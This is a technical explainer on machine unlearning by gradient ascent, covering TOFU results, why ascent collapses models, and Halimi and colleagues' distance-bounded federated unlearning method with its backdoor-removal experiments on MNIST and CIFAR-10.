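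TOFU has two main scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a removed author, the evaluator divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct one. The score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models, and a value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measures of performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so a single measure near zero brings the whole score near zero.

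Zhang and colleagues applied plain ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat. When they removed 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. When they removed 5% or 10%, it peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to a tiny fraction of that. Model utility quickly fell to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Forget quality still rose and fell when they added descent on the retain set.

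Forget quality peaks when the model is closest to the retrained one, then falls as ascent continues. The retrained model's training data excludes the invented authors, but it still writes fluent sentences and assigns some answers higher probability than others. The test can therefore easily distinguish it from a model that produces gibberish.

Developers who use ascent therefore usually stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

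The model collapsed in these runs because billions of tiny weight changes all lowered the same probabilities, not because individual weights grew large. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so each step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. With their learning rate of 0.00001, six steps change each weight by no more than about 0.00006. The weight growth that Garg and colleagues describe happens in longer runs.

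Zhang and colleagues also observed the divergence in a small artificial problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Under plain ascent, the model's predictions on the forget set closely matched the retrained model's within 1,200 steps, but its predictions on the retain set moved further and further from the retrained model's. The same happened when they added descent on the retain set.

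Results for other models are mostly similar. Garg and colleagues report a TOFU utility of 0.00 for Phi-1.5 after plain ascent on 10% of the authors, compared with 0.52 before, even though the figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run that was stopped early. Another measure in their comparison is the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Overlap on forgotten authors | Overlap on retained authors |
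|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Retrained | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| After plain ascent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The retrained model still scores 0.43 on authors who were not in its training data, because it can guess the general form of an answer. Ascent destroyed this ability too.

The same paper reports an exception on a benchmark of memorised training text. Plain ascent on GPT-Neo-1.3B reduced a measure of how easily an attacker can extract that text, from 67.6 to 1.9. The model's reasoning score hardly changed, from 49.8 to 49.7, but its dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5 and it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A short enough run of ascent can therefore leave a model usable. The theorems don't rule this out, since they describe what happens if ascent continues.

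### Margins and retained loss

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ascent pushes a model past the retrained one. Its margin is the logarithm of the correct token's probability minus the logarithm of the strongest alternative's, where a token is a word or part of a word. The margin is measured at the point in each answer where the model is least certain.

On TOFU, with 10% of the authors removed from a Llama model with one billion weights, the retrained model had an average margin of −4.01, which corresponds to the correct word being about 55 times less likely than the leading alternative. After plain ascent, the average margin was 70.58 lower still, which corresponds to the correct word being more than 10³² times less likely, and utility was 0.000. These figures come from one starting model that had already been through a different unlearning method.

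In a run that Yin and colleagues tracked step by step, the loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within about ten steps. The model's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of only 11.8 per token. If their figure is an average per token, as such losses usually are, ascent had made the model far worse than random guessing on data it was supposed to keep. Yin and colleagues called plain ascent "a degenerate boundary case, not a method" and left it out of their main comparison of fourteen methods.

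Adding descent on the retain set can sometimes make ascent settle, if the retain set's gradient grows large enough to balance the forget set's. Since the forget set's gradient doesn't fade, this may not happen before the model is ruined. In tests by Yin and colleagues, ascent combined with descent stopped short of the retrained model's margin in the two smaller Llama models. In the largest, with eight billion weights, it went past that margin and general usefulness collapsed.

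### Leaving the original minimum

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* analyses when combined ascent and descent leaves the loss minimum that training reached. It assumes that the loss is quadratic near this minimum and that every training example has a gradient of exactly zero at the minimum itself. Any update to the weights then comes from the curvature of the loss and is proportional to the model's displacement from the minimum.

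Under these assumptions, the model is certain to leave if

λ ≥ √2 σ / (η [(1 − α) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + α n_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

Here λ is the largest curvature of a weighted average of the forget and retain losses, n_f and n_r are the sizes of the forget and retain sets, B is the batch size, and α is the weight on ascent, with 1 − α on descent. The coherence σ measures how much the losses of different examples curve in the same directions. A companion theorem shows that below a similar threshold, the model returns to the minimum in some cases.

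Suppose each set has 50 examples, with λ = 2, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. With batches of 5, the model is certain to leave if σ is below about 106. With batches of 25, that threshold falls to about 35. For comparison, σ would be 2,500 if every example's loss curved equally along one shared direction. The condition can't hold with batches of 50, because it concerns escape through the randomness of small batches, and a batch of 50 includes every example. In simulations with sets of this size, the condition predicted well which runs would leave.

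Plain ascent can diverge without this randomness. In the quadratic model, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction with curvature h by 1 + ηh, which is more than 1. But the growth can be slow. With η = 0.01 and h = 2, the displacement takes 35 steps to double and about 350 to grow a thousandfold.

The paper treats leaving the minimum as successful unlearning. That criterion is too weak, because a model that leaves may end up anywhere. The quadratic approximation is also inaccurate away from the minimum, where the constant gradient dominates.

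Ascent started slowly in the paper's CIFAR-10 test, which combined ascent on 10% of the training images with descent on the rest. At the lowest level of noise added to the images, the average loss on the forget set rose from 0.0016 to 0.0024 in the first 50 steps. It reached 0.18 after 250 steps and 2.5 after 450, although repeated runs varied widely.

The two-answer model shows why this pattern makes stopping so difficult. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.999, ascent takes about 1,000 steps to lower it to 0.73, then only seven more to lower it to 0.06. An example that starts at 0.99 reaches 0.73 after about 100 steps. If both examples are in the forget set and their scores move independently, the lead in the second is around −900 by the time the first reaches 0.73.

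## In what sense the resulting model is arbitrary

Ascent on cross-entropy loss can go on forever, but that alone doesn't settle what kind of model it leaves behind. Halimi and colleagues argue that several steps of unconstrained ascent will probably produce "an arbitrary model similar to a random model". They make the argument in two sentences, and it needs four premises, of which they state only the first two:

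1. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit.
2. Each ascent step moves to a model with a higher loss.
3. Very many models have a high loss on the forget set.
4. The objective does not distinguish the ones that still work on the retain set from the ones that don't.

### The four premises

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and adding one would give ascent an end point, though not necessarily the right one. A method can overshoot the retrained model even if its loss has a limit. *FaLW* (2026) gives the example of random labelling, which uses ordinary descent to train the model on wrong answers for the forget set. That loss can't fall below zero, yet the updates keep pushing the probability of the correct answer towards zero, and so below the value a retrained model would give it. *FaLW* attributes this to the lack of a proper stopping condition when a method uses only the forget set.

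The second premise is strictly true for a convex loss. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so a step of any size along the full gradient raises the loss. In a deep network, only a small enough step is certain to raise it, and a step on one batch may lower the loss on another. Over many steps, the loss still generally rises.

A linear classifier with 1,000 weights shows why the third premise holds. Requiring one example to have a score below −10 confines the weights to one side of a plane. Changes in the 999 directions parallel to that plane don't affect the score. Some models on that side classify every other example correctly, and some classify none correctly. The fourth premise is true by definition, since plain ascent uses only the loss on the forget set.

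The premises are therefore sound, or nearly so, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the result also depends on where ascent starts and which way it moves. In a linear classifier, every step is a combination of the forget set's inputs, so ascent reaches the weights closest to the trained model's among all those that would give the forget examples their final scores. With one example to forget, the weights keep their trained values in the 999 directions orthogonal to that example's input.

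### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

"Arbitrary" could mean that the objective doesn't determine the final model, that the model depends on incidental choices, or that it behaves like an untrained one.

Without a distance bound, the loss has no maximum for ascent to reach. The resulting model is arbitrary in the sense that it is whichever one ascent has reached when it stops.

The second is also correct, though how far depends on the model. In a linear classifier with one example to forget, the path is a straight line, and the learning rate and number of steps determine only how far along it the model goes. With more examples, their order also matters. Zhang and colleagues found ascent so sensitive to the learning rate in their artificial problem that they chose a rate at which it stayed stable for 2,000 steps. Retraining also depends on incidental choices, but retrained models usually perform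 about equally well, whereas two runs of ascent can differ in whether the model still works.

The third meaning, that the model behaves like an untrained one, is mostly wrong, although the phrase "similar to a random model" suggests it. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each answer a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about ln 10, or 2.30. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is about 10%. Ascent raises the loss on the forget set well above 2.30. At a loss of 20, the correct answer has a probability of two in a billion, and once every forget example has a loss that high, accuracy on the forget set is 0%.

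With ten classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%, and a model needs more information than that to score 0%. Random guesses on 100 images would all be wrong only about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that is wrong every time must still be responding to whatever identifies the right answer. If there were only two classes, swapping its answers would make it perfect. With ten, the right answer may be the class it gives the lowest score.

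A model can have an average loss of 2.30 on the forget set without resembling an untrained one. If a quarter of the images have a loss of 9.2 and the rest have a loss close to zero, the average is 2.30 and the accuracy is 75%.

The comparison with a random model fits better for usefulness on other data, since a collapsed language model produces gibberish, as an untrained one would. But Yin and colleagues found that the loss on retained data can be far worse than an untrained model's. The weights may also have hardly changed. The language model that collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' tests was still far closer to its original weights than to random ones.

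### A model with two weights

A small logistic model illustrates when ascent damages retained data. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, all the examples have the positive label, and training has ended at weights of (3, 3). The example to forget is (1, 0), which has a score of 3, corresponding to a probability of 0.95.

Each ascent step subtracts η(1 − p) from w₁. It leaves w₂ alone, because the forgotten example's second input is zero. Suppose the developer continues until w₁ is −7. The forgotten example now has a probability of 0.0009 and a loss of 7.0, which would keep rising. The effect on a retained example depends on its input:

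| Retained input | Inner product with (1, 0) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.65 | 0.999 |

The forgotten example's score has fallen by 10. Since that example's input has length 1, each retained example's score falls by 10 times the inner product of its input with the forgotten one. The first retained score therefore stays the same, the second falls by 6 and the third rises by 6.

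All four premises hold in the first row: the loss is unbounded, every step raises it, many models have a high loss on (1, 0), and the objective does not include the retained example. Yet the model classifies the retained example exactly as well as before, however long ascent continues. Divergence can worsen a linear classifier's performance on retained examples only through features that the forget and retain sets share.

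If there is any harmful overlap, though, the missing upper limit does matter. The score of a retained example at (0.1, 0.995) falls a tenth as much as the forgotten example's score. It starts at about 3.3, so the model misclassifies the retained example once the forgotten score has fallen by about 33. Ascent always lowers the forgotten score that far, because each step eventually lowers it by nearly η.

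Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which all the retained examples are at (1, ε) and all the forgotten ones are at (ε, 1). Retraining on the retained group alone gives the forgotten group a score 2ε/(1 + ε²) times as high as the retained group's, or about a fifth as high when ε = 0.1. Because the groups overlap, the retrained model still classifies the forgotten examples correctly, so a method that makes the model misclassify them overshoots retraining. They also show that, for some sizes of forget set, combining ascent and descent moves both groups' scores in the opposite direction from retraining.

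### Why deep networks offer less protection

In a linear classifier the inputs are fixed, so examples that are orthogonal at the start remain so. A deep network computes its own features from the inputs, and ascent changes those features too. One hidden unit is enough to show the difference:

h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂

score = v · h

Let v be 1.5 and let u₁ and u₂ both be 2. The forgotten example (1, 0) and the retained example (0, 1) each have a score of 3, and both scores depend on v. Ascent on the forgotten example at first lowers both v and u₁. If the steps are small, v² − u₁² stays constant, so v passes through zero and becomes negative, while u₁ falls and then recovers. When the forgotten score reaches −3, v is −1.5 and u₁ is 2 again. The retained score, v times u₂, is then also −3, so it has fallen as much as the forgotten score even though the two inputs are orthogonal.

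Larger networks have many hidden units, and the predictions on two examples may depend on largely different ones. Dolgova and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for the last layer: a step on one example changes the prediction on another in proportion to the inner product of their hidden features. They also prove that two models with identical predictions can respond differently to the same step if their features differ. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's predictions how much ascent will affect its predictions on retained data. The inner products can also change during ascent, sometimes abruptly, when a ReLU unit switches on or off.

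*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, states that ascent carries no risk of losing desired knowledge when the average gradients on the forget and retain sets are orthogonal. For a deep network, this holds only approximately, and only for a small step. It is also weak reassurance when the model fits its retain set well, because the average retain gradient is then close to zero, and a zero gradient is orthogonal to every vector. The harm in that case comes from the curvature of the retain loss, which the inner product of the gradients doesn't capture.

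### One example or a whole dataset

Halimi and colleagues' claim is about large forget sets. They point out that earlier researchers had used ascent to remove one or a few examples, whereas a hospital or bank that leaves a federation withdraws everything it contributed. They conclude that plain ascent does not work in such cases because the loss is unbounded. The unbounded loss can't be the whole explanation, since the loss on a single example is unbounded too.

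Part of the difference is the number of steps. A developer with one example to remove can stop after a step or two, before the model has changed much. A small forget set doesn't guarantee this, though. The TOFU model that began to get worse after six steps had a forget set of only 40 question-answer pairs.

The size of the forget set also affects the direction of each step. Ascent uses the average gradient over the examples, and averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each one while preserving what they have in common. Suppose that every input in a linear classifier is the sum of a shared part of length 0.1 and an individual part of length 1, and that all these parts are orthogonal to one another. All the examples have the same label, and the forget examples start with the same probability. When ascent lowers the scores of n forgotten examples, the score of a retained example falls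 by this fraction of the amount:

0.01 / (0.01 + 1/n)

| Examples to forget | Fall in a retained score, relative to a forgotten one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 99% |

The forget set in the last row has 12,000 images, the number each client holds when five clients divide the MNIST training set equally. Ascent on a single example works almost entirely through the features that only that example has. As the forget set grows to 12,000, ascent comes to work almost entirely through the shared part, and the model gets worse on the retained examples nearly as much as on the forgotten ones. This supports Halimi and colleagues' distinction between small and large forget sets, though they don't give this reason for it.

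Melamed and colleagues study data with a similar structure, in which each input is the centre of its class plus a much larger individual part. They prove that one ascent step of the right size almost certainly leaves the classifier accurate on new data, and extend the result to removing several examples at once. The step removes only the forgotten examples' contributions and is not meant to make the model misclassify them. The retained examples continue to support the shared class centre. But the theorem requires the overlap between examples to shrink as the dataset grows, which excludes cases like the last row.

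The calculation also assumes that the forgotten examples share no feature that the retained ones lack. If one client's records have a feature that no other client's do, ascent can use it to lower the scores of those records with less harm to the rest. The pixel pattern in the backdoor test is such a feature. Some of the target client's images don't carry it, but removing that client by ascent is probably still easier than removing an ordinary one.

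## The 2022 method that keeps the model within a fixed distance

Ascent on cross-entropy loss never settles, because there is always another model with a higher loss. Halimi and colleagues give it a place to settle by limiting how far it can go. They choose a trusted model, the reference model, and search only among the models near it:

maximise F_f(w) subject to ‖w − w_ref‖₂ ≤ δ

Here F_f is the average loss on the target client's data, w_ref is the reference model, and δ is the maximum L2 distance allowed between the model and w_ref, so the permitted models form a ball of radius δ around w_ref.

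Maximizing the loss within a fixed distance has a solution, unlike unconstrained ascent, because cross-entropy is finite and continuous for any finite weights, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum in a closed ball. In a deep network, ascent may stop at a local maximum with a lower loss. There is also no reason to expect the point of highest loss in the ball to be the retrained model. The bound prevents endless ascent but doesn't determine what loss the developer should aim for.

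Working alone, the target client first computes the reference model. It then runs gradient ascent on its own data and moves the model back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. In the second phase, called post-training, the server sends the result to the remaining clients, who use it as the starting point for a few rounds of ordinary federated averaging. The bound doesn't apply to post-training, so the final model can lie outside the ball.

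Halimi and colleagues call the first phase both projected gradient ascent and projected gradient descent, because raising a loss is the same as lowering its negative. Later papers also use both names.

### The reference model

The ball is centred on the average of the other clients' last local models, not on the original global model, which includes the target client's latest contribution. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Halimi and colleagues describe the result as lying "in the vicinity of the original model".

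The target client can compute the centre without seeing anyone else's model. If there are N clients and they all count equally, the global model w is the average of N local models, so N times w is their sum. The client subtracts its own last local model, w_i, and divides by the number of clients left:

w_ref = (N w − w_i) / (N − 1)

Suppose five clients finish a round with values of 0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 for one weight, and the first client wants to leave. The global value is the average, 0.30. The first client computes (5 × 0.30 − 0.50) / 4 = 0.25, which is the average of the other four values.

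The three models lie on a straight line, with the global model one Nth of the way from the reference model to the target client's model. In the example, the reference, global and client values are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50. The reference model is the global model moved a little further away from the client's. If the client's model is inside the ball, the global model must be too, so the bound by itself doesn't force the model to forget anything, and any forgetting has to come from the ascent.

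The formula needs a correction when clients hold different amounts of data. If the target client's share of the average is p, the average of the others is

w_ref = (w − p w_i) / (1 − p)

The three hospitals described earlier had shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and returned 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, so the global value was 0.41. When the second hospital leaves, the reference value is (0.41 − 0.3 × 0.30) / 0.7, or about 0.457. The averaging code in IBM's *federated-unlearning* repository (2022), which accompanies the paper, gives every client the same weight. This gives the same result as weighting by share when the clients hold equal amounts of data.

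Subtracting the target client's last model removes only what that client contributed in the last round, because the other clients' models still carry traces of its earlier contributions. The ten-point example shows how much can remain. Give each of the ten points, nine at 0 and one at 10, to a separate client, and let each client take one descent step of size 0.1 per round. Training settles at a global weight of 1. From there, the nine clients at 0 move the weight to 0.9 in each round and the client at 10 moves it to 1.9, and these average to 1 again. The reference model is

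(10 × 1 − 1.9) / 9 = 0.9

Retraining would give 0, so the subtraction has made only a tenth of the necessary change. If every client had trained until its weight stopped changing, the local values would have been 0 and 10, and the reference model would have been exactly 0. In this example, the quality of the reference model depends on how much the clients train between averages. When they train only briefly, the ascent must do most of the removal.

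### The step and the projection

Each ascent step is the usual one, on a batch of the target client's data. The client then measures the distance from the reference model. If it is no more than δ, the model stays where it is. If it is more, the client replaces the model with the nearest one in the ball, which lies on the straight line back to the centre:

w ← w_ref + δ (w − w_ref) / ‖w − w_ref‖₂

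For example, a model might have two weights, with the reference model at (0, 0) and a radius of 2. If a step takes the model to (3, 4), it is 5 away from the reference model. Projection multiplies both weights by 2/5 and gives (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly 2 away. The operation is equally simple for a real network and takes little compute compared with calculating a gradient.

A model at the edge of the ball can still move. If the next ascent step adds 0.5 to the first weight, the model moves to (1.7, 1.6), and projection returns it to about (1.46, 1.37). The projection cancels the outward part of the step and keeps most of the sideways part. The model slides along the surface until the gradient points straight out from the centre, after which each projection undoes the whole step.

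In the ten-point example, ascent starts from the reference value of 0.9. With a radius of 2, the permitted weights run from −1.1 to 2.9. The first step on the point at 10 gives −0.01, which is almost exactly right. The second gives −1.01, and the third gives −2.11, which projection changes to −1.1. The weight stays at −1.1 from then on, whereas without the bound it would fall below −100 within 30 steps. The final error is fairly small, but the radius determines it, and the radius is unrelated to the retrained model's weight.

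### The settings and the size of the ball

Halimi and colleagues run the ascent for at most five epochs (passes through the client's data), with batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.01. They also clip the gradient by shortening any gradient longer than 5 to length 5 without changing its direction. For instance, a gradient of (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3, 4).

Gradient clipping can't replace the distance bound because it limits only the length of each gradient, and many short steps in the same direction can still move the model far from the reference model. The two are easy to confuse because the published algorithm calls δ, the maximum total distance from the reference model, the "clipping radius".

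They set the radius to one third of the average distance between the reference model and ten random models. A random model here is an untrained network of the same design. This choice suits their worry that unconstrained ascent leads to something like a random model. If a random model is at the average distance, which is 3δ, and an unlearned model is at most δ from the reference model, the triangle inequality gives

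distance from the random model ≥ 3δ − δ = 2δ

Every model in the ball is therefore at least twice the ball's radius away from that random model. The inequality applies only to weights, and a model can lose its usefulness without moving closer to a random one.

We can roughly estimate the radius from the design of the digit classifier in IBM's repository. The code uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which by default draws each starting weight from a narrow range around zero. Two networks of this design with fresh starting weights are about 20 apart. A trained network is about as far from a random one, or slightly further, which makes the radius about 7. Spread evenly over the network's 1,663,370 weights, a distance of 7 changes each one by about 0.005, roughly half the typical size of a starting weight in the largest layer. Because there are so many weights, the distance varies by well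 under 1% from one random network to another, so ten random networks are more than enough for a stable average.

Whether ascent can move the model that far in five epochs depends on momentum, which Halimi and colleagues set at 0.9. With momentum, each update is the new gradient plus 0.9 times the previous update. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the steps grow to nearly ten times their initial length. With gradients clipped to length 5, the first step moves the model by 0.05 and later steps eventually move it by nearly 0.5 each.

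Each of the five clients has 12,000 MNIST images, so five epochs in batches of 1,024 take about 60 steps. In those steps the model could reach a distance of at most about 25 from the reference model, which is farther than a random model is from it. The model would need at least 22 steps to reach the edge of a ball with radius 7. The bound can therefore affect these experiments, but only from late in the second epoch, and only if nothing stops the ascent earlier.

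### Two versions and two stopping rules

Something else may well stop it, because the method also has a stopping threshold, τ. The radius δ leaves the ascent running but limits where the model can go, whereas τ ends the ascent altogether. Halimi and colleagues changed the stopping rule between the first version of their paper, in July 2022, and the version of October 2023. They also changed the starting point:

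| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent starts from | the target client's own last model | the reference model |
| Quantity compared with τ | accuracy on the client's validation data | distance from the client's own last model |
| Value of τ | 12% | chosen by a search between 2 and 6 |

In the first version, the target client sets aside some of its data for validation and stops the ascent when the model's accuracy on that data falls below 12%, which is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. If the client's digits are ordinary, this is far below the accuracy of a model retrained without them, so post-training has to restore what was lost. Halimi and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy in the first phase and report that the model recovers quickly.

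How close a 12% threshold is to chance also depends on the number of possible answers. With 100 equally common classes, guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the same rule would stop the ascent while the model was still far better than chance.

The first gradients in the first version are also likely to be weak, because ascent starts from the client's own model, which the client has just trained on the data it wants to remove. The reference model doesn't include this last round of training. In the ten-point example, ascent takes three steps to pass 0 from the client's own value of 1.9, but only one from the reference value of 0.9.

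The later rule needs no validation data. It compares τ with the distance between the current model and the target client's own last model, and according to the text the ascent stops when that distance is "smaller than" τ. This may be a misprint for "larger than", which would make sense because the ascent would then stop once the model was far enough from the client's own. As written, the ascent stops at the first check if the reference model is already within τ of the client's model. Otherwise, ascent on the client's data will tend to increase the distance, so the condition will probably never hold and all five epochs will run.

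If "larger than" is the intended rule, the early stop may make the distance bound redundant. The ascent would begin within τ of the client's model and end just beyond τ from it, so the final model would be at most 2τ, plus the length of the last step, from the reference model. For the digit classifier, where the ball has a radius of about 7, any τ up to about 3 would end the ascent before the model reached the edge. The model would never be projected back, and the stopping rule would prevent the collapse.

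IBM's function for the distance between two models returns the squared L2 distance, so for (0, 0) and (3, 4) it gives 25 instead of 5. Comparing its output directly with τ makes the threshold stricter, because τ values between 2 and 6 then correspond to distances of only about 1.4 to 2.4. With "larger than" as the rule, the digit classifier would then stay inside the ball for every τ in that range.

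Squared distances would also change the radius rule. Suppose that the random models are all at a distance D from the reference model. A developer who took a third of D² and then the square root would get a radius of 0.58 D, instead of the 0.33 D that the paper specifies. A model on the edge of that larger ball could be as close as 0.42 D to a random model, which is closer than it would be to the centre, so the inequality above would no longer hold. The repository's helper files contain neither the projection nor the stopping test, so they don't show how the experiments used the function.

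*Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reprints the first version's algorithm for its benchmark, including the start from the client's own model and the stopping rule based on accuracy. Results attributed to the 2022 method can therefore come from two different procedures.

The first version also shortened the rounds of post-training. Each remaining client takes only 25 steps per round, in batches of 128, instead of a full pass through its data. With 12,000 images per client, a full pass would take 94 steps, so a short round needs about a quarter as much local computation. The later version's settings don't include this shortcut.

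### What the federation has to provide

Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, object that the method requires each client to store its latest update in case it decides to leave, and that the reference formula works only if all clients take part in training.

Storage is a small burden for a hospital or a bank, because the client needs only its most recent copy of the model, not a full history of updates as in FedEraser. A copy of the digit classifier takes less than 7 megabytes.

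A more serious difficulty is that the target client may not have taken part in the last round, because in large federations of mobile phones the server selects a random subset of clients each time. Suppose the other four clients in the earlier example had trained without the target client, giving a global value of 0.25. Subtracting the target client's old value of 0.50 would then give (5 × 0.25 − 0.50) / 4 = 0.19. The correct value is 0.25, because the last average did not include the target client's value.

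Not every client has to take part, though. If the target client took part in the last round and knows how many others did, it can use that number in place of N to get the average of the other participants. Halimi and colleagues had small, stable groups in mind, so the objection mainly limits where the method can be used.

Mora and colleagues also class the method as unable to handle simultaneous requests. One reason, visible in the formula, is that when two clients leave together, each subtracts only its own model, so each reference model still contains the other departing client's last contribution. In the five-client example, if the clients with 0.20 and 0.50 leave together, the client with 0.50 still computes 0.25, but the average of the three clients who stay is 0.267. Calculating that average would require both departing models.

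Their remaining complaint is that the radius and the clipping limit need careful tuning. The one-third rule partly solves this by giving a radius without a search. But the fraction is still a choice, and the later version needs a search to set τ. Without a retrained model for comparison, a developer cannot reliably tell which candidate worked best.

### Whether the departing client can be trusted

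The first phase depends entirely on the client that is leaving. Romandini and colleagues point out that this client has direct access to the data to be unlearned, so it can carry out the unlearning and check the result locally. But they add that a malicious client could use the opportunity to plant a backdoor or sabotage the training. Even an honest client has to preserve what the model learned from the others without access to their data, and the distance bound is meant to address this problem.

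Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, extend the objection and cite the 2022 method as one example. An untrustworthy client may return a harmful model, which the server then distributes to the other clients for further training. A client that has poisoned the model is also unlikely to offer its poisoned data for unlearning.

Halimi and colleagues rely on the target client because the remaining clients have no incentive to help it unlearn. This division of labour is sensible when the target client is leaving for privacy, since it then has a reason to do the work. The remaining clients still have to carry out the post-training, but this is brief. The reasoning fails when the server wants to remove an attacker, because the attacker has no reason to do the ascent properly.

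A server that receives each client's model separately can compute the reference model itself and reject any returned model that is more than δ away. This would catch crude sabotage, but a model with a backdoor can still be within δ of the reference model. If the attacker's own last model is that close, so is the original global model with its backdoor intact, and the attacker could return it unchanged and pass the check. The server has no data of its own to test for a backdoor and doesn't know what pattern to look for.

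An honest client may also be unable to cooperate because it has shut down or has already deleted its records, which ascent requires. A hospital that wants to use this method has to run the unlearning before it deletes its records.

These difficulties have led some researchers to methods that the server can run alone. Mora and colleagues describe one by Khalil and colleagues, called NoT, in which the server reverses the sign of every weight in the network's first layer and then resumes training with the remaining clients. NoT requires nothing from the departing client, but the server gets the same unlearned model whichever client leaves.

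Jin and colleagues' own method, FedRemoval, does depend on who leaves. It uses a linear approximation of a network around a pretrained model, which makes the loss quadratic in the weights. For a quadratic loss, a single calculation leads from the trained weights ŵ to the retrained ones:

w = ŵ − H⁻¹ g

g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set at the trained weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. In the ten-point example, the trained weight is 1 and both g and H are 1, so the formula gives exactly 0. For a network, the server has to approximate H, using gradients that the clients uploaded at the end of training. Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can be from the retrained weights, while Halimi and colleagues give no such limit for their method. But FedRemoval requires the federation to train the linear approximation from the start, so it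 can't help a group that has already trained an ordinary network.

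## What experiments with the distance-bounded method found

In Halimi and colleagues' experiments, ascent inside the ball removed the planted backdoor, and one round of post-training repaired most of the damage to the model. Later tests by other researchers were less favourable, and in some the backdoor came back during post-training even though the target client had left.

### The backdoor at each stage

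The first version of the paper by Halimi and colleagues reports backdoor accuracy on MNIST at each stage. With ten clients, the figures were:

| Model | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original global model | 92.32% |
| Reference model | 89.53% |
| After ascent | 0% |
| After one round of post-training | 8.68% |
| Retrained model | 9.91% |

The reference model, at the centre of the ball, still has nearly all of the backdoor. Removing the target client's last model from the average closed only about 3% of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. Staying close to the reference model can't remove the backdoor, so the ascent must have removed it.

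The retrained model's 9.91% is oddly high, because a model that never trained on the pattern should rarely mistake another digit for a 9. The stamped test images probably include genuine nines, which make up 10.09% of the MNIST test set. Halimi and colleagues say they leave out images already labelled 9 when they add the pattern, but they may mean only the training images. If the stamped test images do include nines, a correct model should score about 10%. The 0% after ascent would be an overshoot, since the model would no longer recognise even a real 9 that carries the pattern.

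The distance bound alone did not keep the model accurate on clean (unstamped) test images. Accuracy fell to 46.01% after ascent with ten clients and to 15.46%, not much better than guessing, with five. One round of post-training raised these figures to 94.33% and 94.09%.

The first version's stopping rule, 12% accuracy on the target client's validation data, may explain why the damage was so much greater with five clients. In the later version of the paper, the target client stamps 80% of its images when there are ten clients and 66% when there are five. If the first version used the same shares, the rule would have forced more damage with five clients, whatever the radius of the ball. Once the backdoor is gone, every stamped validation image counts as an error, so with ten clients the ascent continues until accuracy on the clean 20% falls below 60% (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). With five clients,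 34% of the images are clean, and accuracy on them has to fall below about 35%. In both cases, the measured accuracy was below the limit.

### Letters, photographs and mirror images

The later version adds experiments on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters as well as digits. On all three datasets, one round of post-training gave a backdoor accuracy close to the retrained model's. After that round, clean accuracy on MNIST was 95.3% and backdoor accuracy 11.38% with five clients, and 96.6% and 12.35% with ten. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well.

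A second test uses mirror images instead of a pixel pattern. The target client flips 66% or 80% of its images left to right and keeps their labels, so the original model learns to classify mirrored digits. A retrained model doesn't learn this, but it still classifies many of them correctly because a mirrored 0 or 8 looks much like a normal one. On MNIST with ten clients, one round of post-training gave 95.47% accuracy on normal digits and 55.57% on flipped ones. Retraining took more than ten rounds to reach a similar result.

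Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of the mirror test because their retrained model classified 71.14% of the flipped photographs correctly, about the same share as for unflipped ones. A truck is still recognisable when it faces the other way. Like the backdoor test, the mirror test works only if the removed data has a feature that the retained data lacks. When a hospital withdraws, for example, its scans probably resemble those of the other hospitals, so neither test closely matches an ordinary withdrawal.

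The membership inference results don't fill this gap. Halimi and colleagues ran a shadow-model attack and a simpler loss-based one on the unlearned model after a round of post-training with five clients. The number of the target client's records that each attack classified as training data was about the same as for the retrained model, and far lower than for the original. But two thirds of those records carried the pattern and the wrong label. Any model without the backdoor has a high loss on such records, so the loss-based attack classifies them as unseen and largely repeats the backdoor test.

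The method uploads less data than retraining, by a factor that depends on the target accuracy. To reach 98.13% clean accuracy on MNIST in the backdoor test, the method uploaded 167 megabytes and retraining uploaded 453, or 2.7 times as much. One round of uploads from four clients takes about 27 megabytes, so the method needed six rounds of post-training (plus one upload by the target client) and retraining needed 17 rounds. In the mirror test, reaching the same accuracy took 566 megabytes with the method and 1,039 with retraining, or 1.8 times as much. The largest factors were 24 in the backdoor test and 5.8 in the mirror test.

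### An independent comparison of methods

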